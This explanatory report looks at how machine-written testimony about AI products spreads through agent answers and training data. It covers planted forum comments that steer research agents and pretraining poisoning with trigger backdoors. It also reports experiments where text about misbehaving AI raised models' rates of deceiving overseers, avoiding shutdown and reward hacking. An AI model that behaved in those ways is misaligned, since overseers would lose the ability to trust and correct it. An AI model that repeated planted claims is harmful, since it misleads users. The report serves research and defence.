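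Zhang and colleagues counted the sources that Google's and OpenAI's research agents cited, but did not attack either company's products. 404 Media nevertheless writes that planted text can manipulate the agents that power ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Pages open to public contributions made up 12.1% of citations by Google's agent and 0.4% of those by OpenAI's. Google's agent therefore looks more exposed, though OpenAI's may have used pages it did not cite.

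### Asking a chatbot which AI tool is reliable

Antivirus software is the topic in the Cornell Tech study closest to AI systems, since users of both find it hard to see how often they fail. When the agents retrieved the altered page, they named the invented antivirus program in 20% to 60% of reports, depending on the agent. But each topic had only about 16 questions, so these percentages are rough.

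The risk that a chatbot will repeat a planted claim about AI tools depends heavily on how often it searches. Suppose it retrieves a planted page in 60% of its searches and repeats the claim half of those times. If it searches for 20% of questions, as GPT-5 did for advice, the claim appears in 6% of answers. If it always searches, the claim appears in 30%. Questions about AI tools probably lead to more searches than most advice questions, because the products change often.

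Chatbots can also sound surer than their answers justify. In the audit of physical products, ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini. When the researchers repeated a question, on average only 18% of all the products in the two answers appeared in both. This figure would have been higher if ChatGPT had always used the same name for the same product. If recommendations of AI tools vary in the same way, a user could ask twice for the most reliable coding assistant and get two confident, different answers.

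Planted text is only one possible cause of a slanted answer. Models also tend to favour the company they are told made them, as they did in 20 of 24 tests by Lehr and colleagues. A good test would therefore compare how chatbots from several companies answer the same question with and without the planted page.

It would also show whether one planted text works on several chatbots. Żatuchin suggests that it could, because different models tend to favor machine-written descriptions. But when asked the same product question, ChatGPT and Gemini had an average of only 5.4% of their cited sites in common, so a company might have to plant the text in many places.

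### What search companies and researchers have tried

Google changed its spam policies in May 2026 to explicitly cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, according to PPC Land. Reddit says it removes manipulated posts using software and human review. There seems to be no independent test of how much planted text either company keeps out of chatbot answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the sites Google cites in its summaries are more credible than those on the first page of results, but a site's general credibility is weak evidence that any single comment on it is credible.

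Zhang and colleagues tested three defences on research agents. The first blocked Reddit, Wikipedia and six other sites open to public contributions, which stops this kind of attack through those sites. They conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and can fail to reflect the loss of first-hand accounts.

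The second defence was to filter out text with unusual wording. It failed because the planted text was more predictable than ordinary posts, so such a filter would tend to remove real comments and keep the planted ones. The detector Binoculars distinguished planted text from real comments with an AUROC of only 0.65. The third defence was to look for suspicious reports, but a report with planted text closely resembled the agent's normal report on the same question.

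Only blocking worked, and it also removes honest testimony. A chatbot that ignored all forums could not repeat recommendations planted there, but it would miss user complaints like those that revealed the faults in Claude Code before Anthropic's own tests did.

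## What happens when this text becomes training data?

Machine-written text gets into training data, and text about AI can change both what a later model says about itself and how it behaves. But the evidence for these effects comes mostly from experiments in which researchers added large amounts of text, and further training often weakened the effects. No one appears to have traced ordinary machine-written testimony about AI, such as a review of a chatbot, to a later model's claims.

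### From a web page to a training set

FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, shows how developers filter Common Crawl. Suppose someone posts a review of a transcription tool. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the page would go through these steps:

1. Software extracts the text from the archived page.
2. Filters drop pages on a blocklist of adult sites, pages that a language classifier scores below 0.65 for English, and pages with too much repetition or other signs of poor quality.
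3. A program removes near-duplicates within each snapshot of Common Crawl.
4. Further rules drop pages because of their layout. A page goes if, for example, at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters, or at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines.

A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, adds a classifier that scores pages for educational value. Pages that score 3 or more contain 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with 5.4 trillion for those that score 2 or more. Developers then mix web text with other sources, such as books and code. Many keep some of their best material for midtraining, a shorter stage after the main part of pretraining.

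These steps affect which testimony survives, but none of them checks whether the review is true. A long machine-written comparison of tools would pass the rule on short lines, while a thread of one-line replies may fail it. Near-duplicate removal filters out the extra copies of a review pasted on a thousand pages, but not a thousand versions reworded by a model. Because the program checks one snapshot at a time, a page that stays online for years can enter the collection more than once.

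Filters remove most pages with planted comments before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) ran pages with planted comments through filters like those for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and 5.5% of the pages survived. Rules about layout and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filters kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left.

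Complete nonsense can also get through the filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of meaningless text. Common Crawl captured 36 of these pages in two crawls, and one of them appeared among the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. The language classifier scored it 0.985 for English. One page in 36 is close to the 3% that the researchers' own copy of the filters let through.

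### Do the filters favour machine-written text?

Developers often train quality classifiers with the help of language models. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the classifier that filtered the training data for OLMo 2 learned to distinguish ordinary web text from two kinds of good example, machine-written instructions and popular posts from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from scores that a Llama 3 model had assigned. Meta had in turn used scores from a Llama 2 model to filter the training data for Llama 3, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025).

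A classifier like OLMo 2's gives high scores to pages that resemble its good examples. A tidy machine-written guide to AI tools probably resembles them more than an angry complaint does. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) warns that people could exploit such classifiers' weaknesses to get text promoting their agenda into training data.

This is a reason to expect a preference, but it doesn't measure one. The filters may also favour the way people explain things to one another, because the good examples include Reddit posts. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that text from published poisoning attacks, which plant harmful material in training data, passed the filters at about the same rate as comparable clean text. The machine-written share of a training set could therefore be higher or lower than the quarter of web pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate.

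### Model collapse

The best-known worry about such text is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. When models train on the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear first. *Future of AI Models* (2025) explains that synthetic (model-generated) data contain too many of the most likely values and too few unlikely ones, and that the imbalance grows with each generation.

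Suppose users' ratings of a transcription tool follow a normal distribution with variance *σ*². A simple model estimates the mean and variance from *n* ratings, then generates *n* new ones, and the next model is trained only on those.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their own mean. Ratings lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. After *g* generations, the expected variance is

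(1 − 1/*n*)ᵍ *σ*²

With *n* = 100, the variance after 100 generations averages 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. Correcting the estimate for its bias keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% of the original.

Rare reports disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. Initially, 2.3% of the ratings are more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, only about 0.05% of ratings are still that low. These are the worst ratings to lose when judging reliability, because they include the reports of rare, serious failures.

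The speed depends on the sample size, however. With a million ratings per generation, 100 generations would leave 99.99% of the expected variance, so sampling error would be a minor problem for models trained on trillions of tokens. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error, the limits of what a model can represent and the limits of how developers train it. More data doesn't necessarily remove either.

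### What changes when developers keep the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that new text usually joins the old instead of replacing it, and showed that error then stays bounded. In the simplest case, a linear regression, every generation adds a batch of data of equal size. By generation *i*, the newest batch is 1/*i* of the total, and the error it adds is proportional to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds *π*²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model. If each batch replaced the previous one, every generation would add the same amount of error, and the total would grow without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens this result by proving that, with replacement, the error diverges with probability one.

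A bounded error can still be serious. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) considers a training set that keeps growing while synthetic data remain a fixed share *p* of it. The error approaches *p*² times the squared difference between what the synthetic data imply and the truth, rather than falling to zero.

Suppose a tool fails on 6% of tasks, and human-written reports imply that rate while machine-written reports imply 2%. If a quarter of the reports are machine-written, together they imply 5%. The squared error is one sixteenth of what it would be with machine-written reports alone, but adding more reports in the same proportions would not reduce it further.

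Machine-written reviews may well lean favorable. *IdeaLens* (2026) compares the ideas, rather than the wording, in human and machine-written text and finds that models tend to overstate claims and leave out drawbacks. In one example, a machine-written laptop review praises an "ideal equilibrium" of features and mentions no downside, whereas human writers usually included the limitations. The comparison covers many kinds of text but has no separate result for reviews of AI.

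*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies methods that pick out the most important variables in a dataset. Under some conditions, the ranking of the variables can become permanently wrong, even when old data remain. Someone choosing between two coding assistants also needs a ranking, but the proof is about regression, not language models.

By 2026 the main disagreement is over what happens when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* warns that even a small synthetic share can cause collapse, while *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping as little as 1% real data changes the outcome. Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "collapse", which can refer to error that grows without limit or to error that more data cannot remove.

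Text on the web accumulates more than it gets replaced, because many old pages stay online and developers can keep old crawls. Language models have also improved greatly since 2022 while machine-written text spread, so there is no sign of runaway collapse in practice. For testimony, the more relevant worry is that a fixed share of machine-written text in the training data could cause lasting errors, because a model could write better every year and still repeat the same slanted claim about AI.

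### Models that give the wrong name

Some models name the wrong company as their developer, a false claim about AI that is easy to check. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found this confusion in seven. They also collected earlier cases. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent a user who asked for technical details to an OpenAI page. When asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin.

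People suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and blamed common training data that contained OpenAI links. Li and colleagues compared the outputs of models that misidentified themselves with those of other models, and found the outputs too different for one model to be a copy of another. They think that a model gives names that are frequent in its pretraining data if its developer has not trained it to give the right one.

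*Just Ask* (2026) found the same problem in 11 of 41 models. Five named OpenAI, and others named DeepSeek or Anthropic. The researchers suspect that the cause is the smaller sets of examples that developers use after pretraining, which may contain a lot of text from these companies' models. On either explanation, text by or about one AI system became another system's false account of itself. Neither study identified the documents responsible.

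### Where a model's account of itself comes from

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced a model's statements about consciousness, not reliability, back to its training text. She studied two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published saved versions from many points in training. For OLMo 2, these include versions from post-training, the stages in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

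She counted phrases such as "as an AI language model" in the training text. That phrase never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining data. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for OLMo 2's pretraining data, and 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations used to train OLMo 2 afterwards.

OLMo 2 learned the standard denial of feelings from example conversations, although Šekrst had expected it to come from web text, which by then included chatbot transcripts. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model gave "feelings" a probability of about 0.1% as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". After training on about 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations, the probability was 25%. Pretraining had taught the model to write stories in which a chatbot talks about itself, but the model talked that way by default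 only after training on the examples.

So a chatbot's warning that it can make mistakes may come mostly from examples its developer chose, with little influence from scattered web posts. The finding may not apply to larger models, and it doesn't cover what a model says about other companies' products. Few of the example conversations are likely to discuss those products, so web text could have more influence on what the model says about them.

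Training on large amounts of purpose-written text can change how a model describes itself. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter when they assign crews to trading ships. The models later recited the charter and said they preferred following rules to making a profit. Baines and colleagues also cite work in which models learned a document's claims imperfectly when it contained negations, which may be a problem for text that corrects a false claim about AI. None of these researchers asked models how often they make mistakes.

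### Stories about AI and the behaviour of later models

Text about AI might also influence what later models do. A model that has read many stories about deceptive AI could treat deception as normal for an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each version trained on about 550 billion tokens, and only the text about AI differed:

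- The first version used ordinary web text.
- For the second, a blocklist removed text about AI, which it found in 9.3% of the main pretraining data.
- The third used ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly, which made up about 1% of the total.
- The fourth used ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic text about AI systems that behave well.

Language models wrote all the synthetic documents, in the form of news articles, research papers, science fiction and so on. Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the people in charge wanted, for example by deceiving them or avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these situations and left out the rest. The table gives the share of misaligned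 choices before any post-training:

| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations the stories had not covered. Adding stories about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over. The effect may have been small because ordinary web text already contains many such stories. Removing text about AI helped, but much less than adding stories about good behaviour.

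The experiment by Tice and colleagues is direct evidence that machine-written text about AI can change a later model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of testimony on the web. It used about 2,800 documents for each situation they covered. The documents all agreed, and many explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. Real posts about AI contradict one another, and most discuss products rather than whether an AI would resist a shutdown. The experiment also asked models to choose between two written options, which isn't the same as acting. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

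### How much survives later training

In the study by Tice and colleagues, the benefit of good examples mostly survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. After post-training, even the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already recognises.

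OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* partially replicates Tice and colleagues' study with a more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini. OpenAI added about 340 million tokens of the same documents at midtraining, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. On the original questions, the results followed the same order as in the earlier study, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, good and bad examples had mostly similar effects, and both often led to better behaviour than no examples at all. When the model worked as an agent, the examples made no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, which could help it learn to behave well.

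Researchers at Anthropic had earlier run a similar experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing a Claude that often reward hacks and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained actual examples of reward hacking.

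In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. One test task asked for a persuasive phone review, and the model failed if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. Training on documents about how AI behaves may therefore affect how honestly a model reviews products, though Hu and colleagues did not report a separate result for that task.

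Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to cheat on programming tests, and left only small changes in milder behaviour. Hu and colleagues also used 92 to 150 million tokens of text on this one subject, a volume they call a key limitation.

Baines and colleagues found that a few contrary examples can cancel the effect of far more text. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured saving money over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so its description of itself did not reflect the change in its behaviour.

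Documents about how a model should behave work better when later training supports them. Anthropic reports that training on 41 million tokens of such documents, and then on matching examples, reduced misbehaviour by agents more than training on the examples alone. This was true with both 1,250 and 80,000 examples. Developers control those examples, so they can strengthen or cancel much of what a model learns about AI from the web, at least for behaviour they think to train.

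### Why a few documents can be enough for a trigger

All these experiments used a lot of text, but Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a small number of documents can be enough to implant a specific behaviour. The number needed is roughly the same for small and large models. The documents pair an unusual trigger phrase with a particular response, and the trained model gives that response when the phrase appears in its input.

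Evidence that a few hundred planted documents can teach a model to respond to a trigger phrase doesn't show that a few hundred reviews can change what it says about ChatGPT. The trigger phrase rarely appears elsewhere, so little other text trains the model to respond to it differently. Reviews of ChatGPT compete with far more text on the same subject. If 300 reviews joined a million other posts, they would make up 0.03% of the total. The planted documents also all teach the same response, while scattered opinions differ in wording and content.

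A new or obscure product is more vulnerable to planted text. If only 50 genuine pages mention a small company's medical chatbot, 300 planted ones would make up most of the training data about it. Filtering makes this harder but not impossible. If 5.5% of pages with planted comments survive, as in the propaganda study, getting 300 into a training set would take about 5,500 captured pages. No one seems to have tested how many consistent reviews it takes to change a model's assessment of a little-known AI product.

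### What a full trace would require

Researchers have traced parts of the path from testimony to a later model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced a page of nonsense from the web to a training set, but did not trace it into a model. Šekrst connected training text to a model's statements, but the decisive text was a set of examples that developers had chosen. Tice and colleagues showed that machine-written documents changed a later model, but they had added those documents to the training data themselves.

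Open models would make a full trace possible, because their developers publish the training text. A researcher could take a claim in OLMo 2's output about the reliability of a particular AI product, find the pages in its training data that discuss the product, and use a detector to pick out the machine-written ones. Finding the same claim in those pages would not show that the model learned it from them, since people may have made it too. The researcher would have to retrain the model without the machine-written pages and see whether its output changed, then compare that with the effect of removing an equal number of human-written pages instead.

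Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, so repeating pretraining to test every claim would be very expensive. Adding the pages to an existing model near the end of its training would be cheaper. Tice and colleagues found that documents about good behaviour worked almost as well when added only in the last 1% of pretraining. After post-training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout.

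## What happens to shared knowledge when testimony is contaminated?

Machine-written text can damage shared knowledge by leading people to believe false reports or to dismiss true ones. Readers can still learn a good deal from the testimony if they know how much of it is machine-written and which way it leans, but they can become confidently wrong if they ignore the contamination. Experiments on political scandals show that people can benefit from calling true reports fake. No one appears to have measured either kind of damage for testimony about AI.

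### When is it reasonable to take someone's word?

The philosopher David Hume thought that no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers rarely dispute this, but they disagree about what a hearer needs before believing someone.

Reductionists, such as Hume and Elizabeth Fricker, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a report reliable, and that these reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, such as Thomas Reid and C. A. J. Coady, hold that a hearer may believe a report unless there is good reason to doubt it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* notes that reductionism places the heavier burden on the hearer.

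The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes cases for and against trusting testimony by default. It seems reasonable for a traveller in a new country to believe a stranger's directions to a hotel, despite knowing nothing about the stranger. But it seems gullible to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website merely because nothing counts against the claim.

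An anonymous review of an AI tool is more like the blog post. A reductionist could once have trusted a detailed review because few people would bother to invent one, but a language model removes most of the effort. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about science, arguing that looking convincing stops being evidence if it no longer correlates with being true.

Default trust does not help the reader much either. Reid based it on a natural human disposition to tell the truth, which is no reason to trust text from a program whose operator may have told it to praise a product. Knowing that many reviews are machine-written may also be a reason to doubt any one of them. Under both views, a reader of an anonymous review site should then look for further evidence.

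The evidence people use to check testimony may also be contaminated. Coady argued against one form of reductionism on the grounds that people can usually check one person's word only against another's, which makes the checking circular. Someone who checks a suspicious review against ten others has the same problem if one model wrote all eleven.

Neil Levy calls this kind of damage "epistemic pollution" in *Bad Beliefs* (2021). His examples include fake experts and journals that look scholarly but publish almost anything. Levy argues that many people with false beliefs have reasoned sensibly from signs of expertise that others had faked. A reader who trusted Acutus because it quoted a Harvard professor would be a good example.

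### Can a machine testify?

Philosophers such as Richard Moran and Benjamin McMyler defend the assurance view, on which a speaker takes responsibility for what they say and the hearer is entitled to complain if it is false. A program that posts reviews on its own takes no such responsibility, so on this view it would not be testifying. Sanford Goldberg similarly distinguishes people, who can be at fault for asserting something without good grounds, from instruments such as thermometers, which are merely unreliable when they break.

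In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher who privately rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately. The pupils still gain knowledge from the lessons. If speakers can pass on knowledge without believing what they say, a model's lack of beliefs would not by itself stop readers from learning from its text.

For reviews, it matters more whether the text reports a user's experience than whether a model wrote the words. A nurse who has a model polish a review of dictation software is still responsible for what it says. A model may accurately summarise 50 users' complaints, but its summary is not another complaint. If a model invents a customer, the review reports nobody's experience, even if its verdict happens to be right.

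### How much evidence a report loses

A hypothetical example shows how contamination weakens evidence. Suppose people praise a reliable AI system in 80% of their reports and an unreliable one in 30%, while 90% of machine-written reports praise the system whether or not it is reliable. Suppose also that half of all reports are machine-written, which is about the share of new English articles that Graphite found to be machine-written.

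By Bayes' rule, a report multiplies the odds that a system is reliable by the probability of that report if the system is reliable, divided by its probability if the system is unreliable. When people write all the reports, a reliable system gets praise in 80% of them and an unreliable one in 30%, so a favourable report multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.30, or 2.67. When machines write half the reports, those rates become 85% and 60%, and the multiplier falls to 1.42.

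| | All reports human | Half machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a reliable system | 80% | 85% |
| Praise for an unreliable system | 30% | 60% |
| One favourable report multiplies the odds of reliability by | 2.67 | 1.42 |
| Ten independent favourable reports multiply them by | about 18,000 | about 33 |
| One critical report divides them by | 3.5 | 2.67 |

In this example, criticism keeps more of its value as evidence than praise does because machines rarely criticise. If they mostly criticised products instead, praise would keep more of its value.

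Readers who ignore the contamination can become confident in the wrong conclusion. Out of 100 reports on an unreliable system, about 60 would be favourable and 40 critical. Someone who started with even odds and allowed for the machine-written half would become almost certain that the system was unreliable. Someone who assumed that people wrote every report would conclude that it was reliable, at odds of about 6,000 to 1, and more reports would make them more certain. With these numbers, a reader who makes that assumption would reach the wrong conclusion once machines write more than about 43% of the reports.

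Even a careful reader needs to know whether the machine-written reports tend to favour the system. If half the reports are machine-written and 60% of all reports are favourable, the system could be unreliable, with 90% of the machine-written reports favourable, or reliable, with only 40% of them favourable, perhaps because a competitor paid for attacks. Counting more reports would never show which explanation is right.

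### When reports are not independent

Ten reports are worth much less than the table suggests if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* reports are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the errors were independent. The reports therefore carry the weight of only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

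independent ones. With 100 reports and a correlation of 0.1, that is 100/10.9, or about nine. A million reports with the same correlation would be worth no more than ten, because the formula approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows. A flood of similar reviews should hardly move an informed reader, however overwhelming it looks.

Errors can be correlated even without a campaign. Kauk asked 241 models about extinction risk, and their answers were much more similar to one another than human researchers' answers were. If many people ask the same model to compare two coding assistants and post the answers, readers see one judgment many times. Human reviewers also copy one another, so the correlation between errors, *r*, was never zero.

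Dependence also weakens a classic argument for trusting majorities. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if the members of a group judge independently, and each is right more than half the time, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the judgments have a correlation of 0.1, a majority of 101 is right only about as often as a majority of nine independent judges.

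If each judge is right less than half the time, majority votes become less accurate as the group grows. In the invented example, only 40% of the reports on an unreliable system are critical. Even if those reports were independent, the majority verdict of 101 reports would be wrong about 98% of the time.

### When people dismiss true reports

The opposite error is to disbelieve true evidence. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain by calling true evidence fake when everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as an inference in which a denial becomes more credible as people come to believe that fabrication is more common.

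Suppose there is a 10% chance that a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses. If it does, there is a 50% chance that a real user will post a complaint. Whether or not it does, there is a 1% chance that someone will post a fake one. A complaint then raises the probability of the fault from 10% to 85%. If readers believe the chance of a fake is 20%, the same complaint raises it only to 25%. The chatbot's maker would benefit from that belief even if fakes were rare.

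The main test of the liar's dividend is Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), *The Liar's Dividend*, which reports five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake.

For written stories, these false claims raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with no response. In one experiment, they cut the share of participants who opposed the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%. For videos, they had a clear effect in only one of four tests.

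Written stories are the closer match, since most testimony about AI is text. But Schiff and colleagues ran the experiments in 2021 and 2022, and the politicians claimed that the stories were false, not that machines had written them. Some participants may also have backed the politician without doubting the story. Only the last experiment, which asked a clearer question, found lower belief that the politician had made the remarks (about 36%, compared with 44%).

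People may now doubt video more readily. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 German-speaking participants genuine footage of an American politician slurring a speech (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with about 3.0 among those who read the apology.

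Apologising, however, means admitting the fault, and no group saw the video without a response. Doubt about the footage accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings, so apologising may have caused much of the rest by lowering ratings. Neither team found that the false claims directly lowered trust in the media.

Denying that evidence is genuine may be useful even if nobody believes the denial. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that in an international criminal court, a claim that evidence might be AI-generated can help a defendant even if it doesn't persuade the judges in the end. Similarly, an AI company could answer a complaint by asking for proof that the customer exists. A customer who used an anonymous account for fear of losing a job could not safely provide that proof.

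### Why honest reviewers might stop writing

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad goods can drive out good ones. Used-car buyers who can't tell a sound car from a defective one, a "lemon", will pay only for average quality. Owners of sound cars then refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average further.

Something similar could happen to reviews. Suppose 100 people would each write a careful review of an AI tool if readers fully trusted reviews. Each person gains 10 points from being believed if all reviews are genuine, and proportionally fewer as the genuine share falls. The effort of writing subtracts between 0 and 10 points, spread evenly across the 100 people.

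Now someone adds 50 fake reviews that readers can't pick out. Two thirds of the reviews are now genuine, so being believed is worth 6.7 points, and the 33 people who need more than that to make writing worthwhile stop. That lowers the genuine share to 57%, and more people stop. The mix settles at 50 genuine reviews and 50 fake ones. With 100 fake reviews, there would eventually be no genuine ones.

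Real reviewers have other motives, such as anger at a product or a wish to help, and may not notice that readers trust them less. Reviewers with an established reputation can also earn more trust than the average reviewer. The people most likely to give up are therefore careful reviewers whom readers don't know. No one appears to have tested whether machine-written text has driven away reviewers of AI tools.

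### Accusing someone of using AI

Readers may also accuse an honest writer of using AI. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, studied how people explain their suspicions that a text is AI-generated. They collected 74 surveys from high school and undergraduate students in Vermont and 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had used to mark pages as AI-generated. They did not check whether the suspicions were correct.

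Over 90% of the students thought they could at least sometimes recognise AI writing, but they disagreed about the signs. Some looked for flowery words and others for plain ones, and both grammatical errors and their absence were named as signs. Students often took neutrality and a lack of opinion as signs of AI, while Wikipedia editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often react to writing that seems wrong for its setting.

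If readers of AI reviews behave the same way, they may distrust genuine reviews written in any style, mistaking an enthusiastic one for an advertisement and a balanced one for a chatbot's work.

Wikipedia editors also gave less evidence for their tags over time. In December 2025, roughly 80% of the stated reasons mentioned a feature of the text, but by September 2026 fewer than 20% did. Many editors just linked to a noticeboard where others discuss AI-generated pages. Three editors placed about 70% of all the tags, so the tags are far from thousands of independent judgments, and accusations can be correlated just as reviews can.

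Accusing someone of using AI can also be a way to win an argument. Students in the survey read a conversation in which one person answers a disagreement with "this feels very chatgpt", and they were asked why the person said it. Many pointed to features such as dashes. Others thought the speaker wanted to dismiss the other person's view, and one wrote that such a remark "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up".

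Someone who reports a fault in an AI product could easily be accused of posting a machine-written complaint. The accuser doesn't have to show that the product works, and the person who complained has no simple way to prove they wrote it. Even a well-informed reader can suspect true reports, as Altman did when he doubted posts praising Codex despite knowing that the trend behind them was real.

### Are the fears overblown?

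Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They write that false stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, yet the average internet user consumed few of them. Most are consumed by a small group that wants them. Producing more does not increase the demand for them or the time people have to read, and most people get their news from a handful of well-known outlets. They estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance between the two.

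In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the predicted harm to the 2024 elections had not happened. They expect readers to become more selective about whom they trust rather than doubt everything. They think liars could benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend"), but that the size of this benefit depends more on people's existing trust in the liar than on AI.

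Evidence on machine-written text in general partly supports the view that the harm is limited. Such text is less common on the web's most central sites, and the one test for a rise in falsehood found no increase, though the test was weak. Most of the known covert campaigns about AI also reached few people.

But the argument from demand applies poorly to product reviews. Someone choosing a transcription tool wants to know whether it works and comes across false reviews by accident, whereas a strong partisan may seek out false stories about an opponent. Simon and Altay also acknowledge that a flood of text is more worrying when people are unsure whom to trust, and that AI-generated content could matter more where little other information exists. Both conditions probably hold for many new AI products, which no trusted outlet has tested.

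Readers can distrust AI-generated text in general and still be influenced by a particular piece of it. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with a total of 1,223 people. Warning participants about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in it, but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-generated article on their reasoning.

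Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They warn about "swarms", groups of AI-controlled personas that have lasting identities, coordinate, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. By agreeing in different words and in different communities, the personas could create a false consensus and destroy the independence that makes the judgment of crowds valuable. The warning is mainly about politics.

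Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's Internet Research Agency to illustrate the limits of operations that people run by hand. When the agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout, though the agency also aimed to spread distrust. Swarms might avoid the limits that the sceptics describe by joining communities that people already read, as companies' accounts on r/biohackers seem to have done on a small scale.

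The warning is still largely a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms behave, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that no one has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. So far, the sceptics' case is stronger for news and elections, but we can learn little from their evidence about small forums and obscure products.

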